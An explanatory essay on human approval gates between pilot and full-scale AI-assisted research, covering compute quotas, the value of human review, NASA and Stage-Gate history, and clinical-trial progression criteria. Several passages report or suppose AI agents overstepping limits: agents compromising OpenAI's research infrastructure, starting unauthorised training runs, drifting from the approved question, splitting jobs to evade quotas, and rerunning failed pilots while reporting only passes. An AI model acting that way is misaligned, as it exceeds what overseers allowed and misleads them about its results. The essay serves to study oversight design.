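# Human approval gates between pilot and full-scale AI-assisted research

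## What an approval gate between pilot and full scale is

An approval gate is a point that a project may not pass until a named person or group approves. In research, the gate usually comes between the pilot phase and the full-scale phase. The pilot is a small, cheap version of a study, which a team runs to learn whether and how to run the full version. The full-scale phase is the main study, and it uses most of the money and, in computational fields, most of the computing power. Engineers and product developers have used such gates since the 1960s. They matter in artificial intelligence because much of the work on both sides of the gate, including starting computing jobs, is passing from people to research agents, which are AI systems that plan and run experiments by themselves. Approval to scale up the research is separate from the decision to release a product to the public.

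OpenAI estimated in its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents now complete without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It put the share at 35% for the tasks involved in launching a training run. According to its September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

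### One project from plan to expiry

Suppose a team wants to know whether a language model makes fewer factual errors if it is trained on fewer, better-chosen documents. The team estimates that answering this properly would take 200,000 GPU-hours, and it plans a pilot of 2,000 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor, the chip on which most AI work runs.

Before running the pilot, the team writes down its progression criteria, the thresholds that determine which results mean go, amend or stop. For example, the full study might go ahead if errors fall by at least a tenth in both of two small models. If they fall that far in only one, the team changes its method and repeats the pilot. If they fall that far in neither, the project ends. The team has to set the criteria first because, once it has seen the results and has months of work at stake, it can interpret almost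 any result as encouraging.

During the pilot, the team has a quota of 2,000 GPU-hours, which the cluster, the shared pool of machines, enforces by refusing further jobs. The team then assembles its evidence: the results, failed runs, code, hours used and a new estimate of the compute the full study will need. The launch review is the examination of this material, and it ends in a sign-off or a refusal. A sign-off is the recorded decision of a named, accountable person to let the next phase start. Naming the person matters largely because, if the study goes wrong, someone can explain why it had seemed right. The cluster's administrators raise the quota to 200,000 GPU-hours only after the sign-off.

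The signatory has approved limits on purpose, method, computing use, spending and time, and the team and its agents may work within them without asking again. Here the limits could be this one question, two agreed training methods, 200,000 GPU-hours, half a million dollars and ninety days. The approval lapses when the work reaches any of them. On day ninety-one, or on day thirty if the team decides then to pursue a different question, the remaining hours go back to the pool and new work needs a new decision. Expiry is the easiest part of the scheme to leave out, but without it the team could keep using the machines for other studies under an approval meant for one.

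### How a research agent comes to use computing power

To run an experiment on a computing cluster, a researcher writes a program and submits it as a job to the scheduler, the software that shares out the chips. The researcher then waits, reads the output and chooses what to run next. A research agent does the same, usually with the researcher's own access, but it can work at any hour and often runs in several copies at once. *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a loop of designing, running, measuring and revising, and advises researchers to give the loop a stopping criterion and a budget. The scheduler can check whether the account has hours left, but not whether anyone wants the experiment.

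A project's computing use can grow a hundredfold through steps that each look sensible. Suppose an agent gets a promising result from one run. It repeats the run from five random starting points to rule out luck, tries four model sizes to see whether the effect holds, and compares five mixtures of training data. Testing every combination takes a hundred runs, and a careful scientist might have asked for all of them. The growth can also be more gradual. If each round of experiments uses a quarter more computing than the last, a round uses more than a hundred times the starting amount after twenty-one increases. At six hours a round, that takes a little over five days. In both cases, the project can grow this much without anyone deciding whether it should be a hundred times larger.

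Use of AI agents can grow a hundredfold in less than a year. Agent output for the typical research employee at OpenAI rose 124-fold between December 2025 and the late summer of 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. By October the median researcher there was using $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that monthly rate, use would grow a hundredfold in under ten months. Each researcher was by then running the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These figures are not evidence of waste, because they don't measure the chips that the agents' experiments occupied, and OpenAI presents the growth as a sign of faster research.

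### Four ways to keep people in charge

The most direct remedy is per-action approval, which requires an agent to get a person's permission for each step, such as a command or a job. However, the person doesn't review the total. In the example of the hundred runs, the person approves each run separately and never sees a request for all hundred. Someone who must approve every step of 5.7 days of agent work in one day is also unlikely to read much of it closely.

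An approval gate between phases requires someone to decide explicitly, once, how large the full study should be, with the pilot's results available. It doesn't control what happens within each phase. A pilot with no size limit can grow until it is effectively the full study. After the gate, if the full study contradicts the pilot's findings in its second week, no one is required to reconsider the decision.

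An approved envelope fills part of that gap because its limits apply on every day of the work, and a quota can enforce some of them without anyone's attention. Quotas suit hours and dollars, which are easy to count. Limits on purpose and method are harder to enforce, because an agent can drift from the approved question to a neighbouring one while staying within its GPU-hour limit, and a scheduler will not block the job. Finding out whether agents keep to such limits in a working laboratory requires observing them there.

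Restricting work on one model can also shift computing to others. In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI then examined its computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Over the following week, the share of chips going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while use for other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the drop. The restriction was a security measure and wasn't meant to reduce total computing. An approver who wants to cap the total has to set that limit separately, because researchers will find other uses for chips freed by a narrower rule.

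Under monitoring with a power to stop, work starts without an approval decision, and a person or a program watches it and can halt it. This causes no delay while the work goes well, and it can catch problems that no reviewer of a plan would have foreseen. However, nobody has examined whether the work should begin, and the stop comes only after something has gone wrong. On 20 July 2026, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training ran on after discovering that agents had already compromised its research infrastructure.

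The methods work better together than alone because they have different gaps. A gate can set the limits, a quota can enforce the countable ones, and monitoring can check the rest for drift. Only the few steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, then need per-action approval. The Kempner Institute gives its researchers similar advice: a budget for each loop, human review between stages, a check on consequential actions, and more freedom for the agent where less is at stake.

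### Where the idea comes from

NASA adopted phased planning under pressure from Congress. In July 1964, five months after the Ranger 6 probe crashed into the Moon without sending back a picture, Associate Administrator Robert Seamans told the agency to plan new projects in steps, from advanced studies through definition and prototype design to flight hardware. One of the first was Voyager, a planned Mars lander unrelated to the later probes of that name. When the Mariner 4 spacecraft found in 1965 that the Martian atmosphere was much thinner than engineers had assumed, NASA held back the next phase, the preliminary design of landing capsules, until it understood the consequences. Approval gates exist to allow this kind of pause, but according to the NASA history *On Mars*, the delay that gave managers time to think also weakened the momentum such a project needs to survive. In December 1965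 NASA, short of money, dropped Voyager's 1971 mission.

According to NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968), phases exist to give managers an adequate basis for deciding how far to commit. Decades later, the agency's project rules, numbered 7120.5D, added "key decision points", which NASA (2013) describes as gates, and a Decision Authority, the responsible official who gives the approval. NASA Goddard's summary of *7120.5D* attributes the change to outside criticism, including from Congress's auditors, and describes its aim as forcing "a conscious decision" on whether a project is ready to move on.

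The best-known version in business is Stage-Gate, which the management professor Robert Cooper developed in the mid-1980s after watching successful product teams. Cooper recounts in *The Evolution of StageGate* that he got the underlying idea from a manager at General Electric, who saw product development as a series of activities that gather information and so reduce uncertainty. Managers at each gate buy an option on the next stage, and they commit larger sums only as they learn more.

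Cooper (2026), in *Stage-Gate®*, divides a gate into the deliverables the team must bring, criteria that cover both readiness and value, and an output, which is one of four decisions (go, kill, hold or recycle). A "go" also sets the budget, the staff and the date of the next gate. The gatekeepers are the managers who control the resources, so approval comes with funding. Cooper contrasts this with NASA's reviews, where by his account reviewers judged whether a project was ready and never whether it was still worth doing. What happened to Voyager does not fit that contrast well, but the distinction between readiness and value also applies to research. A pilot may show that a team can run the full study but that the answer is not worth 200,000 GPU-hours.

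A gate designed for products can work badly for science. In the interview *Stage-Gate* (2013), Cooper told Five is about a researcher who complained that the process was killing his project because it required a business case, and he did not yet know what the substance he was studying might be for. Cooper responded with a separate version for technology development. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes*, Cooper also called the gate systems of the time too slow and too bureaucratic. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, 2026) described teams that put their effort into slide decks because getting through the gate had become the goal. It also reports that only 30% of projects approved for development succeed in the market, and concludes that gates have not delivered consistently better decisions. The 30% figure alone cannot support that conclusion,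 because the paper gives no success rate for similar firms without gates.

AI agents have led Cooper to want fewer gates. Once an agent can do a stage's analysis in hours, the meeting to approve the next step may cost more than the step, and one manager compared it to "convening an executive meeting to approve a Google search". *Stage-Gate Agentic* (Cooper, 2025) still keeps human judgement wherever a gate commits significant resources, a description that fits the move from pilot to full scale in AI research fairly well. Cooper and Zhao go further and would have gatekeepers say "conditional go" unless they see a good reason to stop. They acknowledge the danger of a "perpetual-go machine", in which a project continues even though new information has made it less attractive, and propose continuously tracking each project's prospects to guard against this.

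Unlike Cooper and Zhao, scientists worried about AI have put the burden of proof on developers. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a forum for researchers from China and the West, met in Beijing. The signatories of its statement included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opposes AI systems copying or improving themselves, or creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, without "explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories believe developers must demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross this line. They differ from Cooper and Zhao because a wrong "go" on a product wastes money that the firm can write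 off, whereas the signatories were concerned about possible catastrophe.

They did not specify who should approve, on what evidence or for how long. On a literal reading, an engineer who clicks "yes" to each of an agent's jobs has given explicit human approval. After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, Clymer and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". They tied their four recommendations to two thresholds. The lower is when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, and the higher is when rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

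One of the four recommendations is that developers should be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs that nobody authorised. The suggested measures are monitoring, limits on the computing power that experiments may use, and a plan for shutting agents down. In the terms used above, this is an envelope with monitoring and a power to stop. These measures would help a company notice an agent that had gone past its approval, but they don't help the person at the gate decide when to grant approval. The recommendations are also the judgement of a small group of experts, who did not test them in a working laboratory. Sixteen months later, in August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology announced an $875,000 project with the Future of Life Institute to work out how people should govern and control AI that can improve itself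 (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

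## When a review is worth its cost, in theory

Running a pilot and having a human review it are separate expenses. The pilot provides information, and a simple program can act on it by raising the quota whenever the results meet the progression criteria. A human reviewer is worth the extra money only if they make better decisions than that program would.

### What the pilot is worth without a reviewer

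Suppose a project's main phase needs 30,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour, or $75,000. The result is worth $200,000 if the idea holds and nothing if it doesn't, and experts in the field give the idea a 30% chance. Launching without further evidence brings in $60,000 on average and costs $75,000, for an average loss of $15,000. A launch makes sense only if the chance of success is above 37.5%, which is the $75,000 cost divided by the $200,000 value of success.

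Now suppose the team first runs a pilot of 300 GPU-hours, for $750. In its experience, 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones pass such a pilot. Out of 100 ideas like this one, 30 are good and 24 of those pass, while 70 are bad and 14 of those pass. A pass raises the chance that the idea is good to 24 in 38, or about 63%. A fail lowers it to about 10%. If the team launches after a pass and stops after a fail, it makes $19,500 on average for each pilot it starts, or $18,750 after paying for the pilot. The team makes all of that by applying a rule it wrote down in advance to the pilot data.

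A pilot can be worth no more than learning for certain whether the idea holds. With that knowledge, the team would launch 30 times in 100 and gain $125,000 each time, an average of $37,500 across all 100. Further research can be worthwhile only if it costs less than this average. *Expected Value of Sample Information* applies the same test to clinical trials. The 300-hour pilot is worth about half of the $37,500 maximum.

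These results change with the price of computing. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) lists median on-demand prices for November 2026 of $1.60 per GPU-hour for chips from 2020 to 2023 and $5.45 for the newest. At $1.60, a blind launch would gain $12,000 on average. At $5.45, the main phase would cost $163,500, and even a passed pilot would not justify it unless the newer chips needed far fewer hours.

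The pass mark matters too, because a stricter one keeps out more bad ideas but also loses more good ones. Wilson, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising error rates in programmes of pilot and definitive trials*, calculated the best balance for OK-Diabetes, a pilot trial of supported self-management for adults with learning disabilities and diabetes. The trial's designers had given an effective treatment an 82% chance of passing and a useless one a 20% chance, close to the rates above. The calculation favoured a smaller and more lenient pilot, with chances of 89% and 39%. Ignoring effectiveness at the pilot stage, which amounts to passing everything, was worse by the equivalent of 66 participants.

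Burt, Button and colleagues (2017), in *The Burden of the "False-Negatives" in Clinical Development*, also found that drug developers lose too many good candidates early. They assumed that the usual early trial passes half of the effective drugs and 5% of the ineffective ones. In their simulation, larger early trials that passed 95% of the effective drugs and 20% of the ineffective ones raised profit by 77%. The larger trials' advantage shrank when only a tenth of the candidates were assumed to work, and the usual trials could do better when costs per participant were high.

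The lenient pass mark, with rates of 89% and 39%, would reduce the value of the computing project's pilot from $19,500 to $12,900. The strict one, with rates of 50% and 5%, would reduce it to about $16,100. Wilson and colleagues assumed that extra participants cost little compared with the value of a better treatment, but the computing project's main phase costs more than a third of what success is worth, so each team has to set its pass mark from its own costs.

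### When a reviewer adds something

Of the 38 ideas that pass, 14 are bad. A reviewer might catch some of these by noticing things that the pass mark doesn't cover, such as a bug in the scoring code or test questions that had leaked into the training data. The reviewer will also refuse some good projects. Let q be the share of passed pilots that don't deserve a full phase, d the share of those that the reviewer catches, and L the loss avoided each time. Let f be the share of good projects that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and G the net gain forgone each time. The review is worth having if

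q·d·L − (1 − q)·f·G > the cost of the review and the delay.

This section draws on *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), an economic model of organisations whose members make mistakes. In the model, an organisation's profit is the gain from the good projects it accepts, minus the loss from the bad projects it accepts, minus the cost of evaluating every project.

In the worked project, q is about 0.37, L is the $75,000 cost of the main phase, and G is $125,000. If the reviewer wrongly refuses a tenth of good projects, those refusals cost 0.63 × 0.1 × $125,000, or $7,875 per review. The review itself costs another $2,000. A reviewer who catches half of the bad projects saves $13,875, for a net gain of $4,000. One who catches 30% saves $8,325, for a net loss of $1,550. The review breaks even if the reviewer catches about 36% of bad projects.

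The reviewer has to make up for the good projects they refuse as well as the fee, and the fee is the smaller loss. Even if reviews were free, this reviewer would have to refuse bad projects at nearly three times the rate at which they refuse good ones. Refusing projects at random does damage, because the average passed project is worth launching. Sah and Stiglitz similarly point out that any scrutiny is undesirable when the set of projects is extremely good. Experiments on how well people judge research proposals can test whether real reviewers reach a ratio of three.

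Refusals are cheaper if they aren't final. Suppose every good team the reviewer turns away can return with more evidence and win approval, at a cost of $5,000 in extra work and delay. G then falls from $125,000 to $5,000, and the review breaks even if the reviewer catches only 8% of bad projects. Of the four decisions in Cooper's Stage-Gate system, "hold" and "recycle" are therefore easier to justify than "kill" when the reviewer is unsure.

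So far L has included only wasted computing. If a bad project could also harm people outside the organisation, for example by letting an agent break into someone else's systems, L should include that expected harm. A 1% chance of $10 million in damage adds $100,000, which lowers the break-even catch rate from 36% to about 15%. An organisation that leaves out harm to others will review too little, because its own calculations will show that reviews cost more than they save. Some projects succeed scientifically but are still too dangerous to scale up. These raise q, and no pass mark based on performance will screen them out.

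The rule assumes that a project which passes its pilot will go ahead unless a reviewer objects. But once L exceeds about $213,000, launching every passed pilot loses money on average, and the sensible default is to launch nothing. The reviewer's job is then to find the projects that are safe to let through. If L is $1 million, a reviewer who still refuses a tenth of good projects must catch about 81% of the bad ones for approving any project to be worthwhile. In terms of the formula, Cooper and Zhao disagree with the IDAIS signatories about the burden of proof because Cooper and Zhao have a much smaller L in mind.

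The size of the loss also determines whether a second signature helps. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared organisations where two people must both approve a project with those where either can approve it alone. Requiring both approvals lets in fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the bad projects and refuse a tenth of the good ones, and that their errors are independent. Together they catch 75% of the bad projects and refuse 19% of the good ones. In the ordinary project, adding the second reviewer cuts the net gain from $4,000 to about $2,350, because the second review costs money and the extra refusals lose more than the extra catches save. With the $100,000 of expected outside harm added to L, the second signature increases the net gain by about $7,600. If both reviewers rely on the same summary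 of the pilot, they will tend to make the same mistakes and the benefit will be smaller.

### How far apart to place the gates

With a single gate between 300 and 30,000 GPU-hours, the reviewer has to judge a run a hundred times larger than anything they have seen. An organisation can instead let each approval cover at most k times the computing used in the phase just reviewed. The number of gates is then the logarithm of the total increase divided by the logarithm of k, rounded up. A hundredfold increase takes two gates if k is 10 (300 to 3,000 to 30,000 hours) and four if k is 4 (300 to 1,200 to 4,800 to 19,200 to 30,000). The limit has to apply to the total computing in a phase, or an agent could stay under it by splitting a large experiment into many small jobs.

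Placing gates closer together puts less money at risk in each decision. With k at 10, a mistake at the first gate wastes $7,500 instead of $75,000. But more gates also mean more fees and more good projects refused, as the table shows for reviewers who each charge $2,000 and independently refuse a tenth of good projects.

| Largest step allowed (k) | Gates | Review fees for a project that passes them all | Good projects that survive every gate | Extra computing if each phase is a fresh run |
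|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $2,000 | 90% | none |
| 10 | 2 | $4,000 | 81% | $7,500 |
| 4 | 4 | $8,000 | 66% | $63,000 |
| 2 | 7 | $14,000 | 48% | $94,500 |

The last column depends on the kind of research. If a later phase continues an earlier one, as when a team resumes a training run from a saved copy, the early hours count towards the total and the extra gates need no extra computing. If each size requires training a new model from the beginning, increasing the size in small steps soon uses more computing than the main phase.

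An intermediate run also has to produce new information to be worth its cost. Suppose the team adds a 3,000-hour run after the pilot, and 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones pass it, the same rates as in the pilot. For each pilot started, the team is then $450 worse off than without the intermediate run. If the intermediate run is more accurate, with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the team is $3,600 better off. Both figures leave out review fees. An intermediate gate makes sense when the main uncertainty is how scale affects the result, and much less sense when the run would only repeat the pilot.

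Researchers already scale up experiments in steps without human approval. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes successive halving, an algorithm for choosing among many settings. The user fixes a total budget, and the algorithm tries every setting briefly, discards the worst half and repeats until one remains. Each round gets an equal share of the budget, so the computing per surviving setting doubles each time. With 64 settings and 30,000 GPU-hours, there are six rounds of 5,000 hours. Each setting gets about 78 hours in the first round, and the two left in the last round get 2,500 each. Having a person approve each promotion would add little, because the algorithm compares settings that have had equal computing, on a measure the user has already chosen.

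Successive halving cannot determine whether the measure is the right one, or whether any of the 64 settings is worth 30,000 hours. It always picks a winner, even from 64 bad ideas. The same paper describes a "doubling trick" for users who don't know what budget they need, which is to keep doubling the budget until the search succeeds. The total is at most twice the necessary budget, but no budget is enough if the idea is bad. An agent that follows the trick from 300 GPU-hours passes 30,000 at the seventh doubling. Successive halving is therefore a good way to allocate an approved budget, but someone else has to decide how large that budget should be.

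### Where a small run misleads

The pass rates of 80% and 20% assume that what happens at 300 GPU-hours says something about 30,000. The best support for this in AI comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to small training runs to predict how a model's average error will fall as it grows. The usual form is

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain at any size. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

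Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted such laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. The predictions were accurate if the researchers had first tuned the small models thoroughly. With 4 combinations of settings per size they found no law, with 64 a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models are unusually sensitive to their settings, so a poorly tuned pilot can make a good method look bad. Thorough tuning is practical because the models are tiny. One run with a billion parameters uses as much computing as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

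The test covered roughly an eightfold increase in model size. Computing rises with the square of size when the data grows in step, so this was about a sixtyfold increase in computing, somewhat less than the step in the worked project. When a forecast extends further, small sampling errors grow and it comes to depend on E, which small runs measure poorly. Lourie and colleagues saw this when they compared two places to put normalisation layers, which keep a network's internal numbers in a steady range. Their small runs favoured the arrangement that the field had taken nearly three years to settle on. But when they estimated E separately for each design, the curves suggested that the other arrangement would eventually perform better, at sizes beyond any they had tested.

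In addition, most projects are about whether a model can do a task, not about its average error. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that task performance closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases it collected. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and others get worse before they get better. Models with the same average error tend to have the same abilities, but only if they learned from the same data. The 2026 paper concludes that small runs have limited power to predict the outcome when a project changes the data. The earlier example of training on fewer, better-chosen documents is such a project, so its team would have reason to add an intermediate phase.

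Other things change with scale for more ordinary reasons. A program that runs well on eight chips can fail on a thousand because of a memory limit or a broken machine. An agent with a hundred times as long to work has more chances to find a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task. Prices can also change between the pilot and the main phase. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in rental prices for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An increase of that size would raise the cost of the main phase to $105,000 and cut the expected gain after a passed pilot from about $51,000 to $21,000. The effect would be the same if the main phase needed 40% more hours than the pilot suggested.

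A human reviewer is more valuable when the pilot is less informative, provided the reviewer knows something the pilot didn't measure. Suppose 70% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones pass the pilot. A pass now raises the chance of success only to 43%, so more than half of the projects that reach the reviewer are bad. The catch rate at which the review breaks even falls from 36% to 17%. A review form should therefore focus on what could change between the small run and the large one, since the pass mark already reflects the rest.

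### Looking again until the result passes

All the calculations so far assume that a team runs its pilot once, but an agent can rerun a failed pilot overnight at almost no cost. If the agent may try three times and report any pass, 49% of bad ideas get through instead of 20%, because a bad idea fails all three only about half the time. An idea that passes then has a 47% chance of success instead of 63%, and the value of the pilot falls from $19,500 to about $11,600, before subtracting the cost of the reruns. A reviewer who sees only the successful attempt can't tell that earlier ones failed.

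Checking a single experiment repeatedly as its data comes in causes a similar problem. Researchers conventionally accept a result if it would arise less than 5% of the time by chance alone. If a team applies this test at two points during data collection, the chance of a false positive is 8%, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The chance is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, and 37% with a hundred. People who do this often believe they are just collecting a larger sample, as *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* points out. The extra looks also catch more real effects, a benefit that *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* weighs against the extra errors. Catching more real effects helps a team decide what to study next, but an approver still needs to know how many times the team looked.

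Clinical trials deal with this through group sequential designs, which fix the number of looks at the data in advance and set a stricter significance threshold at some or all of them. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) compares the three best-known versions for a trial with five looks. Pocock's method replaces the 5% threshold with about 1.6% at every look. Peto's requires 0.1% at the first four looks and keeps 5% for the last. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts very strict and relaxes to about 4% at the end, which suits early data that fluctuate. Newer methods let investigators distribute the 5% over the course of the trial, so they can look at 53% of the data instead of exactly half.

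Under these rules, a trial can stop early because the treatment works. Investigators in Brazil planned to enrol 690 patients in a trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke. At the first look, after 174 patients had completed follow-up, the result was 0.4%, below the threshold of 1.25%, so they stopped enrolment and reported that the treatment worked. However, the decision can depend on which rule is used. *Adaptive Designs in Randomized Clinical Trials* reanalysed a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and found that at the second look the O'Brien-Fleming rule would have let the trial continue, while Pocock's would have ended it for futility. A team that chooses its rule after seeing the data can therefore choose whether the trial continues.

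Ciolino and colleagues explain that interim looks that can only end a study don't increase false positives, but do increase the chance of abandoning something that works. A monitor on a computing project can therefore check every hour whether to halt the run, without any statistical correction. A check that can release the next block of GPU-hours early does need a correction, and the team has to write that correction into the progression criteria before the pilot starts.

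### Whether the queue costs more than the errors

The main practical objection to approval gates is that waiting for reviewers does more harm to projects than the mistakes the reviewers prevent would. The best-known evidence comes from software. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on software delivery, reports no evidence that formal approval by outsiders is associated with fewer failed changes, but does report that it is associated with slower delivery. Teams that had to wait also released their changes in larger batches, which are riskier.

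In the formula's terms, DORA's finding suggests that distant reviewers have a catch rate not much higher than their rate of wrong refusals. If both rates are 10%, the review in the worked project loses $7,100, and hiring more reviewers to shorten the queue would not make it worthwhile. The objection holds for reviewers like these. But most software changes are small and easy to reverse, whereas 30,000 GPU-hours can't be recovered once used. DORA also keeps a role for senior sign-off on decisions that trade speed against business risk, and spending a hundred times more on a project is closer to such a decision than to a code change.

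When a reviewer can tell good projects from bad, the length of the queue matters. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who check AI output. The average wait is the average time per review, multiplied by a factor for how much review times vary and by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the time that reviewers are busy. If a review takes a day on average and the variability factor is 1, the average wait is one day when reviewers are busy half the time, four days at 80%, nine at 90% and nineteen at 95%.

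A reviewer who catches half of the bad projects gains $4,000 before any cost of waiting. If each day of delay costs the team $500, the review pays as long as the wait is under eight days, which requires reviewers to be busy less than about 89% of the time. If chips already reserved for a thirty-day main phase sit idle during the wait, each day costs $2,500, and reviewers must be busy less than about 62% of the time. Letting other jobs use the chips until the sign-off may do more to make review worthwhile than hiring another reviewer.

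A long queue also makes reviews worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer skips any item whose chance of error is below a threshold, and the threshold rises as the reviewer's time becomes more valuable. In one of their examples, risky items become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer stops checking items with a 30% chance of error. The threshold falls when a missed error would do more harm. The model's results include no data from real reviewers, but they show why an organisation can't assume it will catch the same share of errors when its number of projects doubles.

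The queue would be shorter if fewer projects went to review. If gains and losses grow in proportion to the project, the reviewer in the worked example is worth about 8% of the cost of the main phase. A $2,000 review is then worth its cost only for main phases above $25,000, or 10,000 GPU-hours. Smaller projects without unusual dangers can go ahead without review if they meet their progression criteria and stay within a quota. AI companies already ration human attention far more severely at the level of single actions. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent work a week and people read about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

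## Gates in clinical trials, large projects and supercomputing: the record

Clinical trials, large public projects and shared supercomputers all have gates between a small commitment and a large one. Their records show fairly well who decides, on what evidence, and how often they refuse. The records are much weaker evidence on whether gates improve outcomes, because organisations seldom run similar projects with and without a gate.

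### How a clinical trial sets its thresholds

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results. Many British trials treat their first few months as an internal pilot and include those patients in the final analysis. An external pilot is a separate study run beforehand, and its data stay out of the main results. Most of the evidence on internal pilots comes from the Health Technology Assessment programme of the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), Britain's public funder of health research.

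Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, describe how the gate works there. When the investigators apply for funding, they and the funder agree on the progression criteria, the length of the pilot and the date of the review. After the pilot, the investigators report to the trial's steering committee, an independent group that oversees the trial for its funder and sponsor. The committee advises, and the funder decides whether the main phase goes ahead. A separate data monitoring committee applies the statistical stopping rules for safety and benefit. If a trial misses its targets, the funder may let the investigators submit a rescue plan with revised criteria.

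The criteria increasingly come in three bands: green for go, amber for amend and red for stop. Flett, Abdelatif and colleagues (2024), in *Biomarker Driven Antifungal Stewardship (BioDriveAFS) in acute leukaemia*, set these for a trial of 404 patients with a nine-month pilot:

| Measure | Go | Amend | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients recruited per site per month | 0.6 or more | 0.3 to 0.6 | under 0.3 |
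| Adherence to the assigned treatment plan | 75% or more | 50% to 75% | under 50% |
| Valid questionnaires | 90% or more | 70% to 90% | under 70% |

To set a recruitment threshold, trial planners start by dividing the number of patients they need by the number of sites and months. Avery and colleagues advise using a rate per site because hospitals often open late, and a low total by a fixed date could then reflect either late openings or slow recruitment. The Prepare for Kidney Care trial measured the two separately, and a green rating required at least 14 of its 16 planned pilot sites to be open and at least 1.3 patients to be recruited per site per month.

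Adherence matters because patients who switch treatments make the two groups more alike. In the NERVES trial, which compared injections with surgery for sciatica, the investigators agreed to consider stopping if more than half of the injection group went on to have surgery. If exactly half do, the average difference between the groups shrinks by about half, and the trial would need roughly four times as many patients, because the number needed varies with the inverse square of the difference. Teams can allow for some switching when they choose the trial's size, and that allowance is a natural threshold for considering whether to stop.

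The usual measure of data quality is the share of patients who provide the trial's primary outcome. Investigators can check this only if enough patients reach the follow-up date before the pilot ends. If the outcome is measured at twelve months and the pilot lasts six, none will. Investigators then have to use an earlier questionnaire, when retention tends to be higher than it will be at twelve months.

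The choice of pilot sites can also lead to overestimates of recruitment. Investigators like to begin in their own hospitals, where staff are enthusiastic and contracts are easy to arrange, but other hospitals may not recruit as well. The VIOLET trial of lung cancer surgery deliberately chose five pilot hospitals with differing research experience.

Herbert, Julious and Goodacre (2019), in *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot*, audited 134 trials that the NIHR programme approved between 2012 and 2016. A typical trial with an internal pilot planned to recruit 510 patients in 24 months, with a fifth of them in the first third of that time. This works out to about 13 patients a month during the pilot and 25 or 26 a month afterwards. The lower pilot target is reasonable while hospitals are still opening, but it means a trial can pass the gate while recruiting at only half the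 rate that the main phase requires.

Some green bands are more lenient still. Herbert and colleagues criticise the EASI-SWITCH trial for letting recruitment at 75% of target pass without major changes, because a trial that continued at that rate would end up too small. *TaILOR*, a trial of follow-up appointments that arthritis patients book themselves, used the same 75% threshold. It passed by recruiting 76 patients in three months, when it needed 68 and the full target was about 90.

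### A pilot that missed two of its targets

Arundel, Zahra and colleagues (2025) describe one gate in unusual detail in *Surgical wounds healing by Secondary Intention-2 Trial*. Their trial compared a vacuum dressing with ordinary dressings for surgical wounds left open to heal. They planned to recruit 696 patients in 24 months, with the first six months, May to October 2019, as the pilot.

| Measure | Green | Red | Result | Rating |
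|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals open (target 10) | over 80% of target | under 60% | 12 | green |
| Patients recruited (target 100) | over 80% of target | under 60% | 63 | amber |
| Treatment started within 48 hours | over 80% | under 60% | 26 of 27 | green |
| Three-month questionnaires not returned | 15% or less | over 20% | 38% | red |

With four fewer patients, recruitment would also have fallen in the red zone. At the pilot's pace of 63 patients in six months, the trial would have taken five and a half years to reach 696. To finish on time, the investigators had to recruit the other 633 in 18 months, or 35 a month, more than three times that pace.

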